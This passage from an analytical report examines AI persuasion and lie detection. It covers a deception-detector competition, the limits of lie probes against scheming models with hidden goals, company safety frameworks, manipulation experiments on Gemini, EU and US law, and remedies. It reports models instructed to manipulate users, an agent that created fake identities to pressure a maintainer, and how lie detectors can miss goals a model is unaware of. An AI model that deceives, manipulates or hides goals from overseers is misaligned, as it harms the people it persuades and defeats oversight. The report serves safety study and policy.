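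In summer 2026, teams in Cadenza Labs' public competition *Aletheia's Quest* built detectors for models that the organisers had induced to lie in different ways. Al Zami and colleagues later ran their main detector on the eight test sets they could use. Its average AUROC was 0.657, which would have put it 16th of 30. They report that the winner in one category had the suspect model judge its own transcript. That method could be fragile, since it relies on the model to cooperate.

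### Two hopes for lie detectors

Whether these weaknesses matter depends on what people want from a detector. Cooney and colleagues distinguish the weak hope that detectors will be one useful auditing tool among several from the strong hope that they will support confident claims about what a model believes.

The weak hope requires much less of a detector. A detector could help investigators even if it responded to misconduct in general rather than to lying, because they would follow up its alarms by other means. It could also specialise in one kind of deception. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that an organisation choose a probe to match the kind it fears most, and their experiments with artificial examples suggest that this often works when the kind is known in advance. Cooney and colleagues thought in June that the weak hope was plausible, and the probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues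 published in October makes it more plausible.

The strong hope is for statements such as "there is a probability of at least 95% that this model does not believe it has a certain goal". A company might want to rely on a statement like that before releasing a powerful model. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal. The model denies it, and a detector as good as the probe was on the Bird Labs model, which catches 94% of lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest denials, raises no alarm. The chance that the model has the goal is now:

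(0.20 × 0.06) ÷ (0.20 × 0.06 + 0.80 × 0.98) ≈ 1.5%

This would easily meet the 95% standard. But the 94% figure comes from one model whose lies were already visible in its chain of thought. If the detector caught only half of the lies told by a model that was really scheming, the chance would be 11%, which would not meet the standard. To meet it, the detector would have to catch about 80% of such lies. Nobody can measure whether it does without examples of those lies, so Cooney and colleagues consider the strong hope well out of reach for current methods.

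Cooney and colleagues still think lie detection is worth pursuing, because evidence about a model's beliefs could settle questions that its behaviour can't. A single dangerous action may look just like a one-off mistake, but evidence that the model also held a harmful goal would be a reason to expect more such actions. Even a perfect lie detector could miss a harmful goal, however, if the model believed it was telling the truth when it denied having one. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that pursues a harmful goal without being aware enough of the goal to report it.

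## How companies and governments limit persuasive AI

Companies and governments have mostly tried to limit manipulation and to make bots identify themselves. Few of their rules affect an AI that persuades people with true but selected facts.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities it checks for in new models. Under the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold for this capability if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and people could misuse this ability to cause severe harm on a large scale. The company calls the threshold exploratory because research on such harm is at an early stage.

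The company could publicly release a model that reached the threshold only after judging the remaining risk acceptable. Possible safeguards include training the model to refuse, monitoring its use and suspending accounts. Google DeepMind recommends less protection against theft for such a model than for one that could automate AI research, because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself. This reasoning is plausible, though slow harm is also harder to notice.

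The framework lets the company take rival models into account. If a competitor already offers an equally manipulative model with weak safeguards, releasing another adds little risk. This reasoning makes sense for one company, but if every developer followed it, none would need strong safeguards. The framework acknowledges that its safeguards will protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones.

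### How Google DeepMind tests for manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement. Some talked to a model told to use manipulative tactics in pursuit of a hidden goal. Others talked to a model that also had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone. The rest read slanted information cards. A second AI searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency.

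The model used at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of its replies when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it did not. On policy questions, both versions were more persuasive than the cards on most measures, but neither was clearly more persuasive than the other. The manipulative version did better on one measure in the investment task and one in the health task.

The policy result is a problem for any safeguard that works by removing manipulative tactics. The model used these tactics less than a third as often but was still about as persuasive, presumably because it still chose arguments for one side.

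Results from India also differed significantly from the British and American results in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country may be a poor guide to results in another.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a smaller test with 610 British participants. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective. A test of this size could easily miss a modest improvement. Even if 421 people had talked to each model, the test would have had a nearly 50% chance of missing a rise from 40% to 47% in the share who changed sides.

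Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a summary of tests on the next model, gives a highest odds ratio of 3.6 for changes in belief, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. This was below the alert threshold, a warning level that the company sets short of the real one. An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups, and its practical meaning depends on how common the outcome is. If 20% of people who read the cards changed sides, their odds would be 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. With an odds ratio of 3.6, the share among people who talked to the AI would be:

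(3.6 × 0.25) ÷ (1 + 3.6 × 0.25) ≈ 47%

If only 5% of the card readers changed sides, the same ratio would imply about 16%. The summary doesn't give the underlying shares or the ratio that would trigger an alert, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came to triggering one.

King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in these experiments does not necessarily predict real-world behaviour. The experiments also didn't cover long-term use. King says Google DeepMind plans to study audio, video and AI agents next. The framework treats manipulation as something customers might misuse a model for, so the threshold isn't designed to catch a company that steers its own users.

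### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

OpenAI, by contrast, has dropped persuasion from the main risks it tracks. Persuasion was one of four in the 2023 trial version of its safety framework, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only three. The company's list of capabilities for further research doesn't include persuasion either.

OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion by relying on its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave, restricting the use of its products for campaigning and lobbying, and investigating misuse. The framework tracks a risk only if it meets several conditions, including that the harm would be sudden or impossible to undo. Persuasion usually works gradually, which is probably one reason the framework doesn't track it. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion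 as an issue for society and regulators.

These measures limit what customers do with a model but don't require OpenAI to measure how persuasive a model is before releasing it. The company could therefore miss a sudden increase in persuasiveness, such as the 3.5-point gain between two versions of GPT-4o.

Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but said the capability was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments. In 2025 it relaxed its ban on campaign and lobbying material to allow more legitimate political work, but continued to prohibit uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target particular voters.

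xAI does assess manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists it as one of three dangerous capabilities that the company checks for, alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

Grok 4.20 also beat the debaters and canvassers, as did models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All were commercial products, so the companies' frameworks did not prevent the sale of AI that could out-persuade experts. The frameworks weren't meant to, since even Google DeepMind's threshold depends on severe harm and not on whether a model beats human persuaders.

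### European law

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban covers only systems that also materially distort somebody's behaviour and, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". It has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

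These conditions exclude most of what persuasion experiments measure. An AI that steers a shopper towards a sponsored book costs her a few dollars at most. If a chatbot tells a voter five true facts and leaves out a sixth, a regulator would have to show that the omission was a manipulative or deceptive technique, that it changed her decision, and that significant harm was likely to follow. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban also does not cover lawful persuasion.

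The condition about harm also makes violations of the ban hard to test for in advance. Akbulut and colleagues used small stakes partly because causing participants real harm would be unethical. Experiments like theirs can show that a model changes decisions, but can only suggest whether it would change decisions that have serious consequences.

The Commission's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is broader. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess and reduce. Its definition of harmful manipulation covers persuasion as well as deception, and mentions attempts to influence large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. An AI adviser that steered a minister by choosing which facts to present could fall within this definition.

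OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed the code's safety chapter. OpenAI has therefore agreed to assess a risk that its own framework no longer tracks. However, the code gives developers considerable freedom to decide how much risk is acceptable, and it doesn't bind a campaign that builds a chatbot on someone else's model.

The AI Act also requires chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. It does not require them to say whose interests they serve. Separate EU rules require political advertisements to name their sponsor. Legislators wrote these rules with ordinary advertisements in mind, and it is less clear how they apply to a long private conversation.

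### American law

In the United States, most rules on persuasive bots concern disclosure. A California law in force since 2019 forbids passing off a bot as human to deceive people and influence a sale or a vote. The law allows a bot to argue for any candidate if it is clearly identified as a bot. Utah and Maine also have disclosure rules for some chatbots used in business.

There seems to be no general US federal rule requiring political campaigns to disclose when voters are talking to a chatbot. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that limits on robocalls apply to AI-generated voices, so callers generally need consent, but the ruling did not cover typed conversations. Later that year, the Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules for AI in campaign advertising, though it said that the existing ban on fraudulently impersonating a candidate applies whatever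 technology a campaign uses.

Stricter laws would face legal obstacles in the United States. The Constitution strongly protects political speech, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI content about elections. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

Rules requiring an AI to disclose that it is an AI wouldn't have helped the voters in the basic income experiment. They knew they were using an AI, but not that it had instructions to change their minds. To protect them, a law would have had to require the assistant to disclose that aim.

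### Tests of common remedies

Researchers have tested several remedies, at least indirectly. The first two rows below come from experiments by Salvi and colleagues and by Hackenburg and colleagues. The last row compares two experiments by Costello and colleagues, so it is a less exact test.

| Remedy | What researchers measured | Without the remedy | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning and "Sponsored" labels | Share of shoppers choosing a sponsored book | 61.2% | 55.5% |
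| Human message length and speed | Change in agreement with a policy | About 14 points | About 10 points |
| Accurate arguments only | Increase in belief in a conspiracy theory | About 12 points | 4.6 points |

The evidence for labels is the weakest. The small difference in the first row could be due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In Tomaino's experiments, people who believed they were talking to an AI even changed their minds more.

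Labels can still expose deception about who is speaking. The agent that created several fake identities to pressure a software maintainer relied on seeming to be several people. An honest label would have exposed the trick, even though it would not have made any single argument less convincing. But the sender has to apply the label, and people running a covert operation have no reason to do so.

Limits on length and speed remove the AI's advantage over experts, but the slowed AI was still as persuasive as a coached elite debater. It could also hold thousands of conversations at once, so a 90-second delay would hardly hinder a campaign. Shorter messages may not always be less persuasive, since halving their length did not make an AI less effective against conspiracy theories. A limit on all chatbots would also frustrate people who want a long, quick answer about their tax return, while a limit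 only on persuasion would require somebody to decide which conversations count as persuasion.

Accuracy requirements seem to work best when the truth is mostly on one side. An AI arguing for a conspiracy theory runs short of material if it can't invent evidence. On a question such as the state pension age, both sides have plenty of true facts. The most persuasive AI in the 2025 British study would make about 22.5 claims per conversation, with 30% of them inaccurate. If a rule simply removed the inaccurate ones, it would still make about 16. Each doubling of the number of claims went with about 2.6 points of persuasion in the later experiments, so the loss would be roughly:

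2.6 × log₂(22.5 ÷ 15.75) ≈ 1.3 points

That is a small part of an estimated 15.9-point effect. The calculation is rough because it combines two sets of experiments and assumes that claims cause the persuasion. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, which supports the same conclusion.

An accuracy rule would still be worth having, because listeners can't reliably spot false claims themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend mainly on the people who build and deploy the AI. Such a rule could be enforced at least roughly, since an automated checker's ratings in the 2025 study agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers. But an adviser could obey the rule perfectly and still leave out every fact that favoured the other side.

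Another proposal is to withhold data that could help train a persuasive AI, such as conversations labeled with how much each changed the listener's mind. But a reward model trained on such data helped commercial models much less than open ones. Prompting a model to use facts, which requires no such data, added about as much persuasiveness as the open models gained from the reward model. A large shop or campaign can also collect its own data by tracking which conversations lead to a sale or donation. Withholding public data would therefore mainly slow down people with few resources, including researchers who want to check what companies are doing.

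People could also consult several AIs, which helps only if the AIs have different biases. A minister could ask her staff to do this routinely, but voters are less likely to do it, as the poor response to the campaign texts in Wisconsin suggests.

Limiting how many people an AI reaches may do more than limiting what it says. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that login and identity checks already restrict which platforms a bot can use. They also cite evidence that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than how persuasive it is. Restrictions on fake accounts and mass texting would make even a very persuasive AI harder to use, but they wouldn't affect chatbots that people open themselves. For those, outside audits that look for a consistent slant seem more promising. Monitors built on lie detectors could help catch false statements, but not true ones that an AI has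 selected to mislead.

### The case for open access

Restrictions also have drawbacks, because AI can use the same skill to inform people. It can talk people out of false conspiracy theories and give them more information in a conversation than a human can. To leave people better informed, it only has to be more accurate than the advocacy it replaces. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some of the models they tested were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate. They also warn that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to tell which ones matter.

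Cheap persuasion could also help small groups compete with rich ones. A local charity that cannot afford professional canvassers might be able to pay for a chatbot, and in the charity experiment the AI increased donations by more than the canvassers did. A ban on campaigning with commercial models could hurt such a group more than a national party, which can hire writers or run an open model on its own computers.

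This argument is stronger for charities that already have an audience than for those that have to find one. If everyone has an equally persuasive AI, the advantage goes to whoever can pay to reach the most people, usually wealthy groups. Open access would then make it cheaper to produce a good case but do little to equalise how many people each group reaches.

Restrictions also give power to whoever writes them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI companies could tilt public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A company would treat both sides of an abortion referendum alike if it refused to let its model argue for either, but it would be taking part in the campaign if it allowed only the side it considered accurate or harmless. Governments could also misuse such rules by calling their opponents' arguments manipulative.

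These objections are much weaker against rules on fake identities and hidden sponsors. A small charity can make its case without pretending to be many people or hiding who is paying, and such rules don't require anyone to judge which side is right.
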